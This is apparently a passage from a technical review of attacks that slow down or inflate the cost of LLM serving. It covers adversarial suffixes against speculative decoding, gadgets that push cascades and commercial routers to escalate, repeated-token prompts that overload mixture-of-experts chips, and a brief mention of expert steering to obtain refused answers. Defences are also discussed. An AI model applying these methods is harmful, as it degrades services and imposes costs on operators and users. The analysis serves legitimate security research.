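The speed-up falls much more than the accepted length, which is hard to explain. With Medusa on Vicuna-13B, accepted length on mathematics fell 8 percent, from 2.51 to 2.32, while the speed-up fell 57 percent, from 3.39 to 1.46. The 3.39 is itself suspicious because each cycle includes a full pass of the target, so producing 2.51 tokens per pass should not make decoding 3.39 times as fast as plain decoding. The speed-up also exceeds the accepted length in all of the paper's other Medusa and Hydra results on prompts without a suffix. The plain decoding may have run on slower code. The accepted lengths are the better measure because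 they don't depend on timing.

**ADSD**, from July, has a score that follows the acceptance rule more closely. A drafted token always passes if the drafter gives it less probability than the target does, so only overconfident guesses can fail. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding*, maximise

Σ *q*(*v*) max(0, log *q*(*v*) − log *p*(*v*))

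and subtract a KL penalty for changing the target's answers. Early positions in the answer count more. They optimise a single suffix of five tokens on ten mathematics problems and reuse it everywhere.

The main target is a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model with a separate 0.5-billion-weight drafter that proposes ten tokens at a time. On the school mathematics set GSM8K, the attack raised the average time per answer by 62.3 percent, from 26.05 to 42.29 seconds, and accuracy fell from 82.1 to 80.2 percent. A random suffix raised the time by only 16 percent. Two newer schemes for verifying the draft did not help, and slowed down by 65 and 66 percent. With the same drafter, a 32-billion-weight target lost 22 percent of its decoding speed, compared with 36 percent for the 14-billion-weight one.

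**Speedbumps** followed in October. Jones and colleagues score the expected number of accepted guesses in a cycle,

*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + *r*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>3</sub> + …

where *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the chance that guess *i* passes if the ones before it did. The products matter. With five guesses at 0.8 each, the sum is 2.69. Halving the chance of the first guess halves the sum, to 1.34, while halving the chance of the fifth lowers it only to 2.53. The search minimises this sum, so it concentrates on the start of each draft.

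The attack has two versions. Speedbump-P estimates each *r* as the target's probability for the drafted token, and needs only the proposed tokens from the drafter. Speedbump-D uses the overlap Σ min(*p*, *q*), and needs the drafter's full probability distribution. Each version produces one 20-token suffix per task, which the attacker places inside an article or a question.

Jones and colleagues also ran the scores from the other two attacks through their own search. On mathematics, the average accepted length started at 3.70. Mistletoe's score reduced it to 3.56 and ADSD's to 3.42, while their own two versions reduced it to 3.09 and 2.90. They attribute part of the difference to the logarithm. Lowering a token's probability from 1 percent to 0.01 percent greatly improves a logarithmic score, but the token was already almost certain to be rejected. The comparison uses only the scores, without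 Mistletoe's fresh suffix for every prompt or ADSD's more favourable position, so it does not rank the complete attacks.

The table gives results from each paper. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and ROUGE-L measures the overlap between a summary and a human-written one. EAGLE-3 is a small drafter that uses the target's internal state.

| Attack | Target and drafter | Task | Tokens per target pass | Speed | Quality |
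|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistletoe | Vicuna-13B, EAGLE-3 | Mathematics | 5.95 → 2.79 | 5.47× → 1.83× | Not scored |
| ADSD | Qwen2.5-14B, separate model | Mathematics | 6.03 → 3.68 | 81 → 52 tokens/s | Accuracy 82% → 80% |
| Speedbump-P | Vicuna-13B, EAGLE-3 | Mathematics | 5.93 → 4.60 | 3.44× → 2.74× | Accuracy 27% → 18% |
| Speedbump-P | Vicuna-13B, EAGLE-3 | Summaries | 5.68 → 1.77 | 3.40× → 1.42× | ROUGE-L 24 → 10 |
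| Speedbump-D | Vicuna-13B, separate model | Code | 2.75 → 1.88 | 2.10× → 1.50× | Accuracy 15% → 12% |

The drop from 5.68 to 1.77 on summaries means the target needed 3.2 times as many passes for each token. This is the largest effect Jones and colleagues found. Speedbump-P cut accepted length by an average of 43 percent on summaries, 19 percent on mathematics and 10 percent on code across seven drafting methods.

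### Do the answers survive?

Sun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both report that their attacks slow the model down but leave its answers largely intact. Jones and colleagues tested this on mathematics by adding a penalty for changing the target model's probabilities. At the strongest setting, the model regained most of its lost accuracy, but the attack lost 66 to 95 percent of its effect on accepted length in all but one configuration. They conclude that the attack works mostly by changing what the target model writes. When that model drifts into strange text, the draft model has difficulty predicting its next tokens.

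Mistletoe offers little evidence against this. Sun and colleagues did not check whether the model's answers were correct, although a program could have done so for two of their three test sets. They measured repetition and perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns high probability to a text. In their detailed test, perplexity was 2.5 for ordinary answers and 49.2 under attack. It was 334.1 when the attack lacked the measures meant to preserve the answers, so those measures help, but 49.2 is still far from normal.

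The KL limits are also very loose, ranging from 5 on mathematics to 15 on code. Assuming natural logarithms, a divergence of 5 means that tokens the model would normally write have become about 150 times less probable on geometric average, and 15 means about three million times less probable.

ADSD is the more serious challenge, because Wang and colleagues did grade the answers. Removing their KL penalty lowered accuracy to 70.3 percent and reduced tokens per pass only slightly further, from 3.68 to 3.46. Preserving the answers therefore reduced the effect by about 9 percent, compared with 66 to 95 percent in Speedbumps.

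The drafter probably explains most of this difference. Wang and colleagues' main drafter is a separate small model that reads the suffix itself. In one of their examples, the small model working alone answered a question about selling duck eggs with text about Android programming. The 14-billion-weight model began with some stray code, then recovered and solved the problem correctly. A suffix can evidently derail a small model without derailing a large one for long, so the two disagree even though the large model's answer is correct.

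The exception in Jones and colleagues' test, Speedbump-D against a separate drafter, fits this explanation. It kept cutting accepted length by 12 to 16 percent however strong the penalty was. The other drafters in that test take the target's internal state as input, so it is harder to disrupt them without also affecting the target. All of Mistletoe's drafters are also of this attached type.

Wang and colleagues report that ADSD cut the speed of EAGLE-3, an attached drafter, by 76.9 percent while accuracy fell only from 63.8 to 57.5 percent. This slowdown does not fit their figure of 0.908 tokens per pass under attack. Every pass yields at least one token, so 0.908 is too low to be a full count. If the count leaves out the token that the target supplies, the speed should have fallen by only about 61 percent. The result needs to be replicated before it can be treated as strong evidence.

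ADSD also preserves the output only in a limited sense. A program that checks the final number gives the reply full marks, but anyone who reads it can see the stray code at the start. The attack also places its five-token suffix after the marker that opens the model's turn, as if the model had already begun its answer with those tokens. Someone who can only type a message or plant a document normally can't write there.

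On present evidence, an attacker can slow down a model that has a separate drafter while its answers stay correct, at least on mathematics. With an attached drafter, nobody has convincingly shown more than a small slowdown without damage to the answers. Jones and colleagues tried only one kind of penalty on one task, so a better attack may exist. The attacker may not care if the answers are damaged, since the extra computation is the same either way.

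### Does code or summarising suffer more?

ADSD made code answers take 141.8 percent longer and summaries only 30.4 percent longer. Speedbump-P had four times as much effect on summaries as on code, where several of its suffixes were no better than random ones.

Part of ADSD's figure comes from longer answers, and making a model write more is a different attack from slowing its decoding. Wang and colleagues did not match the answer lengths. On code, decoding speed fell by 30.5 percent, which accounts for a 44 percent rise in time. The remaining increase implies that the answers grew by about 68 percent. On mathematics and summaries, by the same calculation, they grew by only 4 to 6 percent. The absolute times are odd, because 26 seconds at 81 tokens per second makes about 2,100 tokens, four times the stated limit of 512.

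Even measured by speed, ADSD hurt code more than summaries, by 30.5 percent compared with 18.9 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that code has more speed to lose because it is normally easy to draft, whereas the two models already disagreed often about how to word a summary. Jones and colleagues suggest the opposite, that code is so predictable that an attack has little room to make the models disagree.

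Both may be right, for different attacks. Jones and colleagues' results agree with ADSD when the set-up is similar. Against a separate drafter, Speedbump-D cut accepted length by 32 percent on code and 6 percent on summaries, while Speedbump-P cut it by 17 percent on code and 32 percent on summaries. An attack that confuses the drafter seems to do most damage where drafting normally goes well, as it does on code. An attack that changes what the target writes has more ways to do so in open-ended text such as summaries.

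ADSD visibly degraded the output on these tasks. Its suffix, built for mathematics, lowered the share of working programs from 83 to 68 percent and the ROUGE-L score of the summaries from 0.204 to 0.043, so the summaries had almost no wording in common with the reference texts.

### What the attacker must know

All three searches are white-box, so the attacker needs the target's weights and at least the drafter's proposals. This is realistic for an application built on a popular open-weight model and its published drafter, but not for a closed model.

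A suffix prepared on one system often fails on another, and Speedbumps shows that suffixes transfer worse when the model they act on more is replaced. Speedbump-P's suffixes act mainly on the target. When Jones and colleagues built them against a separate drafter and then switched to other drafters, the suffixes kept about 70 percent of their usual effect on summaries and did better on mathematics than suffixes made for those drafters. They kept only 12 to 43 percent between Vicuna-13B and Vicuna-7B, two sizes of the same model. Speedbump-D's suffixes, which act more on the drafter, carried over almost completely between the two Vicunas when both used the same separate drafter, but had almost no effect on mathematics and summaries when the drafter changed.

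Mistletoe's suffixes also transferred between drafters. Suffixes made for EAGLE-3 cut Medusa's accepted length on mathematics from 2.51 to 1.67, a larger drop than from suffixes made for Medusa itself. Since the target model stayed the same, this is good evidence that the suffixes work through the target.

The models in these tests are old. Vicuna-13B solves about a quarter of the mathematics problems and 15 percent of the programming ones, so its answers were poor even without an attack. Several recent open models come with drafting heads that their developers trained together with the model, but none of the three papers attacks such a model. *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) found that these heads work better on unfamiliar text than drafters trained after the main model. When the language changed from English to Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland, the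 heads on two models kept 81 to 84 percent of their accepted length, while the drafters trained later kept 70 percent. The heads may also be harder to confuse on purpose, though this is speculation.

### What changes on a busy server

Jones and colleagues ran one request at a time on research software, whereas a busy host processes requests in batches. They note that batching leaves less speed-up for an attack to remove. How much remains depends on the workload, as two tests without an attacker show. Liu and colleagues measured a gain of 21 percent in batches of 128. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested programming agents on Qwen3-8B and found that EAGLE-3 gave a speed-up of more than 2.5 times at a batch size of 1, but speculative decoding became slower than plain decoding once the maximum batch size exceeded 32.

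*An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (2026) points out that batch size depends on the stream of requests and the scheduler, so the operator does not choose it directly. A drafter that is worth running when traffic is light can therefore become a burden when traffic is heavy.

A busy server also changes the maximum slowdown an attack can cause. Jones and colleagues argue that an attack can at most remove the speed-up and leave decoding slightly slower than without speculation, but their own measurements suggest the maximum is somewhat higher. In one test with sampling, EAGLE-3 produced 1.49 tokens per cycle on attacked summaries and ran at 0.96 times the speed of plain decoding, so each cycle took about as long as 1.55 ordinary steps. If every guess failed, decoding would take about 55 percent longer than without speculation.

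The worst-case slowdown is even larger on a server with no spare arithmetic capacity. With five drafted tokens, the target model processes six positions per cycle. Plain decoding needs one position for each token produced, while speculative decoding needs 1.6 at an acceptance rate of 0.8 and six at a rate of zero. The extra positions take almost no time while the chip is waiting for memory, but once arithmetic is the bottleneck, they could make decoding up to six times as slow as it would be without speculation. A sensible host would turn speculation off long before that, but the "slightly slower" limit holds only on a lightly loaded machine.

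An attacked request needs more steps, so it keeps its place in the batch and its memory for longer. If its accepted length falls to a third, it occupies the place three times as long. The attack does not necessarily add computation to each step that the request shares with others. In the serving engine that Ma and colleagues measured, the target model checks the full number of drafted tokens for every request, whether or not it accepts them.

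### Faster but less efficient on ordinary text

The three attack papers report speed but not energy. Speculative decoding can save time and still use more electricity on ordinary inputs, so an attacker may not have to lower the acceptance rate much to turn an energy saving into a loss.

Dutta and colleagues also found this on models other than the small Vicuna. With a separate drafter, Qwen3-8B solved mathematics problems 1.19 times as fast as plain decoding but used about 10 percent more energy. On programming problems, it ran 1.09 times as fast and used 25 percent more energy. Coordinating the two models took 6 to 10 percent of the running time in some set-ups. The worst results were for Llama-70B on summaries, where all three methods they tried slowed decoding and raised energy use by 30 to 59 percent.

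Ma and colleagues tested conditions closer to those of a large host, using data-centre chips, a production engine, 11 models, five drafting schemes and batches of up to 64 requests. Their results were more favourable to speculation. With a single request, the best scheme for each model saved a median of 54 percent of decoding energy. At a batch size of 64, the best scheme still saved 15 to 52 percent, but several others increased energy use.

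The saving shrinks because batching already spreads the work of fetching the weights over many requests. Checking drafted tokens takes most of the energy in ordinary dense models, and at large batch sizes the rejected tokens add noticeably to the energy used. With one drafter, Qwen3-4B checked 16 tokens at a time and accepted fewer than three. On Nvidia's H100 chip, this drafter stopped saving energy between batch sizes of 16 and 32. On the H200, which has about twice the memory bandwidth and so reaches its arithmetic limit at a smaller batch size, it stopped saving energy at 16.

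Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive, because each checked token may need weights from different experts. Ma and colleagues found that drafting by copying earlier text wasted energy on every such model they tried, even with a single request.

A change of subject or language can make speculative decoding waste energy, which is what an attacker tries to do. On a Qwen model for programming, one drafter had 5.9 tokens accepted per check on code but 2.0 to 3.0 in conversation. At a batch size of 64, it saved 51 percent of the energy on code and wasted energy on conversation. In Romansh, every drafter wasted energy on two of the mixture-of-experts models, even with one request at a time.

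Ma and colleagues also found that the number of accepted tokens needed to break even on energy rises with the batch size. The same attack is therefore more likely to make speculation use more energy than it saves on a busy machine. They measured only the graphics card's energy use, and their prompts were short. With long contexts, memory remains the bottleneck in larger batches, so speculation keeps more of its benefit.

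### Watching acceptance and falling back

The obvious response is to count accepted tokens, which the software has to do anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest switching a request to plain decoding if its count drops well below what is normal for that kind of prompt. Jones and colleagues list the same idea for future work, but neither group tested it.

Using failed guesses to detect attackers would raise many false alarms, because somebody writing in Romansh or chatting with a programming model would look much like an attacker. Whatever the reason for the failures, the server can measure whether speculation is a net benefit for this request at the current load and stop speculating if it isn't. Stopping doesn't harm an innocent user. *AgentSpec*'s results suggest that a host should do this even if nobody attacks it.

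Falling back reduces the work only to that of plain decoding, so the attacked request still loses the whole speed-up. In the example with five drafted tokens, the worst amplification factor falls from 3.69 to about 2.95. Jones and colleagues observe that losing the speed-up achieves the attacker's aim.

A gentler response is to draft fewer tokens when guesses fail. Dutta and colleagues tested a common rule that starts with 20 drafted tokens, adds two when every guess is accepted and otherwise removes one. If every guess failed and drafting a token took 5 percent as long as a target pass, always drafting 20 tokens would take twice as long as plain decoding. If the rule never went below one token, it would add about 7 percent over a 500-token answer. Jones and colleagues switched off such adaptation for the separate drafter because it would have reacted to the attack and obscured what they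 wanted to measure. Some real systems may therefore resist the attack better than theirs did. *Nightjar* (2025) is one of several designs that adjust speculation while the server is running.

Changing the drafter should defeat suffixes that degrade a particular drafter's predictions, as Speedbump-D's do, but Speedbump-P's would mostly keep working. Changing the target model would stop more suffixes, but the answers would be different and perhaps worse.

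Filtering the prompt is less promising. Random-looking suffixes raise a prompt's perplexity, but ADSD's suffix is five tokens long and follows several worked examples, so it barely affects the average. Checking short stretches of text separately might find it, but would take more computation and produce more false alarms. An attacker could also require the search to use natural wording.

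## Choosing which model or expert does the work

In speculative decoding, the large model still checks every token of the answer. A service can save more compute if some requests never reach the large model, or if each token passes through only a small part of it.

### Cascades, routers and experts

A *cascade* first tries a model that uses little compute. A *judge*, usually a small language model, scores the question and answer together, and if the score is too low, the software sends the request to a model that uses more compute. A *router* picks a model from the question alone, which avoids generating an answer that is then discarded. A *mixture-of-experts* model selects among its own experts for every token.

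Descriptions of commercial products often fail to distinguish cascades from routers. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) cites Microsoft's model router as a deployed cascade, but that router picks a model from the query alone, which makes it a router by the paper's own definition. Cascadeflow, an open-source tool from Lemony.ai, is a cascade. Reported savings are up to 60 percent for Microsoft's router and up to 85 percent for Cascadeflow.

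To make a router use a larger model than necessary, an attacker has to make an easy question score as a hard one. In a cascade, the attacker can either make the judge reject a good answer or make the smaller model answer so badly that even a well-functioning judge passes the question to a larger model.

### The price of an escalation

Suppose 1,000 requests cost $1 on the cheap model, $0.10 on the judge and $20 on the strong model. If a share *e* of the requests escalates, the cascade costs 1.10 + 20*e* dollars.

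| Share escalated | Cost of 1,000 requests | Compared with the strong model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.10 | 90% less |
| 20% | $5.10 | 75% less |
| 50% | $11.10 | 45% less |
| 94.5% | $20.00 | the same |
| 100% | $21.10 | 5.5% more |

If ordinary traffic escalates 20 percent of the time, the amplification factor cannot exceed 21.10 / 5.10, or about 4.1. An attacker who sends one request in ten and always forces an escalation raises the total bill by 31 percent. A router with the same prices has almost the same maximum factor, but its worst case costs 0.5 percent more than using the strong model alone, because it never runs both models on the same request.

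### Attacking the cheap model and its judge together

Sun, Chen and Li built 33 cascades, 23 with two models and 10 with three. Their attack adds eight tokens to a question, in four blocks of two. The blocks alternate between pushing the first model towards a wrong answer and pushing the judge to escalate. In the blocks aimed at the judge, the search favours tokens that keep the first model's answer wrong, so that they don't undo the effect of the previous block.

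A setting *p* controls how the attack treats wrong answers. With *p* = 1, the attack tries to escalate every question. With *p* = 0, it tries to get every wrong answer accepted and to escalate only the questions that the cheap model still answers correctly.

The table gives results on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about text passages. The low-compute model is Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights, and the strong model is Phi-3.5-MoE.

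| Input | Escalated | Token cost | Seconds | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 42% | 102 | 4.6 | 84% |
| Random suffix | 78% | 215 | 7.3 | 69% |
| Attack on the cheap model only | 87% | 243 | 8.0 | 70% |
| Joint attack, *p* = 1 | 91% | 255 | 8.2 | 66% |
| Joint attack, *p* = 0 | 26% | 61 | 3.3 | 16% |
| Strong model alone, ordinary questions | 100% | 277 | 8.5 | 87% |

The rise from 102 to 255 is the paper's headline increase of 148.9 percent. "Token cost" is a proxy for computation, not money. The paper calculates it by multiplying the number of tokens by each model's size, counting output tokens three times as heavily as input tokens, and dividing by the length of the question. The same attack increased the time taken by 77 percent.

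A random suffix achieves about three quarters of the increase without any search. Either the judge or the cheap model is easily disrupted by stray text, so an honest user could trigger the same weakness with a badly formatted question. Attacking only the cheap model achieves most of the remaining increase. The joint attack adds another 12 units, which is less than the variation between repeated runs, though it did clearly better on some other tasks.

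The experiment also doesn't show whether attacking both parts is necessary, because Sun and colleagues did not report an attack on the judge alone that pushed it to escalate every answer. The judge-only attack they tested tried to escalate correct answers and get wrong ones accepted.

Across ten combinations of a two-model cascade and a task, the joint attack raised token cost by 26 to 149 percent, with a median of about 53. The largest increase was on SQuAD. In all ten, the attacked cascade still had a lower token cost than the strong model alone. The evidence for raising cost is limited, because the detailed results cover only three of the 33 cascades. The others were tested only with suffixes made elsewhere with *p* = 0.

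One of the three systems runs three models in sequence. Attacking its second judge raised the token cost on SQuAD by 120 percent, compared with 88 percent for attacking the first. Getting past the first judge only sends a question to the middle-sized model, which may still answer it well enough that the question goes no further.

The search requires the cascade's weights and the correct answer to the question, and it builds a new suffix for each question. Each block may take 300 steps with 512 candidates per step, so a single question can require testing about 600,000 suffixes. This takes far more computing than one escalation adds for the victim. A version without gradients was slightly weaker but still worked.

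Filters were only partly effective against the attacks. On a set of financial headlines, the joint attack raised the token cost of a smaller cascade from 13.4 to 22.5. Removing text with suspicious characters lowered it to 17.4, and removing improbable text lowered it to 18.5. Stricter settings caught more attacks but damaged ordinary questions. The strictest version of a filter that counts characters per token stopped about 80 percent of the attacks but altered 46 percent of the ordinary questions.

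### Wrong answers can save money

With *p* = 0, the attack on SQuAD cut the share of correct answers from 84 to 16 percent. It also lowered token cost by 40 percent, which would have looked like an improvement to an operator who monitored only spending. The cheap model gave wrong answers and the judge accepted them, so those requests never reached the expensive model.

Costs also fell when Sun and colleagues applied suffixes made for small open models to cascades of commercial models. The drop was 10 to 45 percent in every commercial cascade they tested, although they describe costs as rising in the paper's discussion. In a cascade of Grok-3-mini and Claude Opus 4.5, the cost fell from $0.38 to $0.21 and accuracy fell from 94 to 75 percent.

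Cost rose in only four of the 36 transfer tests. The clearest rise came when ALBERT replaced the original judge in a small cascade. The original judge had accepted so many wrong answers that accuracy fell to 21 percent. With ALBERT, accuracy fell only to 52 percent, but token cost rose by 59 percent because ALBERT, as intended, escalated more of the bad answers to the strong model. A cascade facing such an attack therefore has to lose either accuracy or some of its savings.

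Monitoring should cover both rises and falls in the escalation rate. A sudden fall with no change in the traffic is a reason to check the answers.

### Must a cascade be weaker than its best model?

Sun and colleagues argue that the weakness is structural. They compare the cascade with its strongest model used alone. Both give the same answer to every escalated question, so any difference comes from the questions that stop early. With two models, the cascade's extra error rate is

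*P*(accepted) × [*error*(cheap) − *error*(strong)]

where both errors are measured on the accepted questions only. If the strong model would have done better on those questions, the cascade makes more mistakes even without an attacker. An attack can widen the gap by getting more of the cheap model's answers accepted, or by making the accepted ones worse.

The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends on the strong model being better on the accepted questions. The paper calls this a mild condition, though its own results include an exception. A cascade of GPT-2 and Phi-3-medium got 78 percent of the financial headlines right, while Phi-3-medium alone got 76 percent. The difference is four questions out of 200, too few to show that the cascade was really better. Still, the condition can't be taken for granted, because the judge tends to accept questions that the smaller model can answer,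 and these may include some that the strong model gets wrong.

Under attack with the *p* = 0 suffixes, the cascade got 21 percent right and the strong model alone got 63 percent.

This argument concerns accuracy. The structure also limits the host's cost, which in the invented example is at most 5.5 percent above that of running the strong model alone. The possible loss of accuracy is much larger, because it depends on how badly the cheap model can be made to perform.

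### Fooling a router

A router chooses a model without an answer to judge, which makes the attacker's task simpler. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) attacked four open-source routers in *Rerouting LLM Routers*. One compares the question with earlier questions whose best model is known. Another learns numerical profiles of models and questions and matches them. The other two are a BERT classifier and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that rates difficulty. The researchers set each router's threshold so that about half of ordinary questions would go to the strong model.

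Their attack puts a short string, which they call a confounder gadget, in front of the question. The search needs no gradients:

1. Start with a string of identical tokens.
2. Pick a position at random and try 32 random replacements.
3. Keep whichever string gets the highest difficulty score, and repeat up to 100 times.

The search for a gadget can run without any question attached, and the resulting gadget works on almost any question. Finding one took 6 to 31 minutes on a single graphics card. A plain instruction to treat the question as complex did not work.

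When the attacker had full knowledge of the router, the gadgets moved between 73 and 100 percent of the "easy" questions to the strong model, and in half of the twelve tests they moved all of them. No question moved from the strong model to the weak one. Gadgets made for one router also worked on others, but how well they worked depended on the pair of routers. On a large multiple-choice test, they moved between 16 and 82 percent of the easy questions.

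Unlike most attacks on speculative decoding, this one leaves the answers largely intact. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 44–50 percent to 63–67 percent because more questions reached the strong model. The gadget only has to change the router's decision. The few stray tokens it adds before an otherwise normal question usually don't affect the strong model's answer.

These tests mostly measured which model each question was sent to, rather than how much computation it took to answer. In most of them, the "strong" model was Llama-3.1-8B and the "weak" one was a compressed Mixtral-8x7B, which gives worse answers but has more weights, so moving a question from Mixtral to Llama does not necessarily increase computation.

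Ordinary customers also have a reason to use the attack, because it gets them better answers. If an application's flat price is based on most questions going to a cheap model, a customer who adds a gadget gets the expensive model for the same price. Shafran and colleagues call this arbitrage.

Their gadgets were easy to detect at first because they looked like gibberish. For one router, a perplexity filter caught 97 percent of the altered questions and wrongly flagged 3 percent of ordinary ones. The researchers then made the search favour gadgets with normal perplexity, and the same filter caught none. They suggest watching instead for accounts whose questions go to the strong model unusually often. That would help against a customer seeking better answers, but less against someone who spreads requests over many accounts.

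### Tests on commercial routers

Shafran and colleagues tested the same gadgets on commercial routing services in late 2024, using 72 open-ended questions. They had no access to the routers' internals and did no further searching for gadgets.

- **Unify** chose between GPT-4o and Mixtral-8x7B and normally sent 49 percent of the questions to GPT-4o. The gadgets moved 79 to 91 percent of the rest, and the bill rose from $0.13 to about $0.22, a factor of 1.7.
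- **NotDiamond** normally sent 82 percent to GPT-4o. The gadgets moved 15 to 21 percent of the rest, but also moved 1 to 3 percent of the hard questions to the cheaper model.
- **OpenRouter** normally sent 96 percent to Llama-3-70B. Nine of the 40 gadgets sent everything to GPT-4o, which raised the bill from $0.03 to $0.25, and others had no effect.

The researchers left out a fourth service, Martian, because it appeared to send every question to the same model whatever the settings.

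They conclude that NotDiamond was more robust than Unify, but it also saved less money. Only 18 percent of its questions went to the cheaper model before the attack, so the attack raised GPT-4o's share of the traffic by at most about three percentage points. OpenRouter saved a lot of money, and the attack removed all of that saving. Most gadgets failed against OpenRouter, but an attacker needs only one that works and can keep reusing it.

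These results are two years old, and the services and the models behind them have probably changed. Sun and colleagues used newer commercial models in 2026, but in cascades they built themselves, so their results don't show how today's commercial routers would respond.

### The same arithmetic can take longer

Each expert layer in Mixtral-8x7B sends every token to two of eight experts, so texts of the same length require the same amount of arithmetic. Their processing times can still differ because large hosts often spread the experts over several chips, an arrangement called expert parallelism.

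Suppose eight chips hold one expert each and the host processes a batch of 16,384 tokens. Each token goes to two experts, which makes 32,768 pieces of work. If the gate spreads them evenly, each chip gets 4,096. If every token goes to the same two experts, two chips get 16,384 each and the other six get nothing. The total work is the same, but the model cannot continue until the busiest chip has finished, so the expert part of the layer takes four times as long.

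Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepetitionCurse*, give the general limit. If *M* chips hold *E* experts each and every token uses *k* experts, the busiest chip can have at most

min(*k*, *E*) / (*k* / *M*)

times its fair share. For Mixtral on eight chips this is 1 / (2/8) = 4. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, each of eight chips holds 16 experts, so all eight chosen experts could sit on one chip and the limit is 8.

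Energy should rise by less than time because the chips do the same arithmetic. It should still rise because idle chips draw static power while they wait. Huang and colleagues did not measure this.

### RepetitionCurse

The gate uses each token's internal vector to choose which experts process it. Developers train the gate to spread ordinary text evenly across experts, but text far from the training data can be spread unevenly. RepetitionCurse uses prompts that repeat one token many times. The tokens' vectors become nearly identical, so the gate sends almost all the tokens to the same few experts. The attacker needs no search and no knowledge of the model, and almost any token in the vocabulary works.

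Huang and colleagues measured the time to the first token of the answer, which is mostly the time needed to process the prompt. They used servers with eight Nvidia chips each and replaced none, half or all of the requests in a batch with attack prompts. The table gives the slowdown when all the requests were attacks.

| Model | Experts used per token | 2 chips | 4 chips | 8 chips | 32 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
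| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 1.23 | 1.75 | 2.48 | – |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1 of 16 | 1.08 | 1.48 | 1.91 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 2.15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 of 128 | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.22 | – |
| Kimi-Linear (instruct version) | 8 of 256 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.28 | 1.63 |

Replacing half of the requests slowed Mixtral on eight chips by a factor of 1.61 and also delayed the ordinary requests in the batch.

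The slowdown grows with the number of chips, so the hosts that spread their experts most widely are the most exposed. The slowdown stays well below the theoretical limit because the attacker cannot choose which chips hold the overloaded experts. With Mixtral on two chips, the two selected experts are on different chips in some layers, and the attack does not slow those layers.

The total slowdown also depends on how much of the model's running time goes to expert work. On eight chips, the expert computation took 2.68 times as long in Mixtral and 1.89 times as long in Qwen3. The total times would fit the formula for a slowdown in one stage if expert work normally takes about 88 percent of Mixtral's time and 25 percent of Qwen3's.

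Mixtral's result is not typical of the models people use now. Of the 139 popular open models that the researchers surveyed, 76 have Mixtral's design, but newer models are downloaded much more. The eight Qwen3 models had about three and a half times as many downloads as those 76 combined. The newer designs with many small experts slowed by a modest 20 to 29 percent on eight chips, but some large hosts use far more chips, such as DeepSeek, which spreads DeepSeek-V3's experts over 32 when it processes prompts.

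The often-quoted factor of 3.06 for Mixtral comes from a separate test on a commercial service. Huang and colleagues sent 100 attack prompts and 100 ordinary ones, each 20,000 tokens long, and asked for a one-token reply. The average wait was 25.8 seconds for the attack prompts and 5.3 seconds for the ordinary prompts, a ratio of 4.9. The 3.06 figure is the lower bound of the 95 percent confidence interval. Across the eight commercial models they tested, that lower bound ranged from 1.5 to 4.7.

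Uneven expert loads may not explain all of this. A ratio of 4.9 is above the limit of 4 for Mixtral on up to eight chips, and that limit applies only to the expert part of the work. GPT-OSS-120B slowed by at least 2.3 times on the commercial service but by only 1.22 times on the researchers' own eight chips. The service may have used more chips or handled the two sets of prompts differently in some other way. The commercial test is therefore good evidence that these prompts were slow on real services, but weaker evidence of the cause than the controlled test.

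Fei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Misrouter*, also influence the gate, but to get answers that the model should refuse rather than to slow it down. They search for prompts that steer tokens towards chosen experts.

### Spreading the load again

Hosts already move experts between chips to even out the work. DeepSeek's load balancer measures which experts are busy and rearranges them periodically, for example every ten minutes. Huang and colleagues tested it using a score for how concentrated the work is on the busiest chip. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on 32 chips, the score under attack was 0.38 when the balancer had measured only ordinary traffic, and 0.33 when it had measured attack traffic too.

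Preparing for the attack gave better results. This method tries every token in the vocabulary, finds the experts that repeated tokens go to, and puts those experts on different chips. It lowered the score to 0.25. On 16 chips, it lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.13. Neither method helped Llama-4-Scout, because that model uses one expert per token. If all the tokens go to the same expert, one chip gets all the work wherever that expert is placed.

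Using fewer chips per model also reduces the exposure, and the researchers recommend it as a stopgap, but the host loses some of the efficiency gained by spreading the experts out. Limiting how many tokens one expert accepts would bound the delay directly. The surplus tokens would have to go to another expert or skip the layer, which could change the answers.

Rejecting repetitive prompts looks easier. Huang and colleagues consider a perplexity filter but advise against it, because computer code also has low perplexity and the filter would need a second model. However, their attack prompts had perplexities between 1.1 and 2.0 at every length they tested, while code had perplexities between 3.8 and 11.8, which suggests a filter could tell them apart. Counting repeated tokens would need no second model and should catch this attack, although it might also block some legitimate tables or logs.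 The count probably would not stop an attacker who used an open model's weights to find varied text that overloads the same experts. Huang and colleagues describe that search mathematically but did not run it, because their attacker has no access to the weights.

An attacker who can alter the stored model doesn't need special text. The gate in each layer is a single table of numbers, and flipping one high-order bit can make a number enormously larger. A few such changes might send most tokens to one expert for every user. In the scheme of Gu and colleagues, this is another route to the same bottleneck. If the number of experts per token stays fixed, altered weights can unbalance the load only up to the limit set by the number of chips. The host could detect the change by comparing the gate's weights with a trusted copy.

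## Deciding when to stop writing or reasoning

Routing changes how much computation each token takes, but the model largely determines how many tokens it writes. It continues until it picks the *end token*, a special token that closes the answer, or reaches a limit set by the deployer. This makes stopping a form of input-adaptive computation. A model that wrote 4,000 tokens in reply to every message would waste most of them, but no message could make it write more.

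Suppose, as a simplification, that the end token has a probability of 1 in 300 at every step. Answers then average 300 tokens. If an attacker lowers the probability to 1 in 3,000, the average rises to 3,000 tokens, or to about 870 if the deployer cuts every answer off at 1,024.

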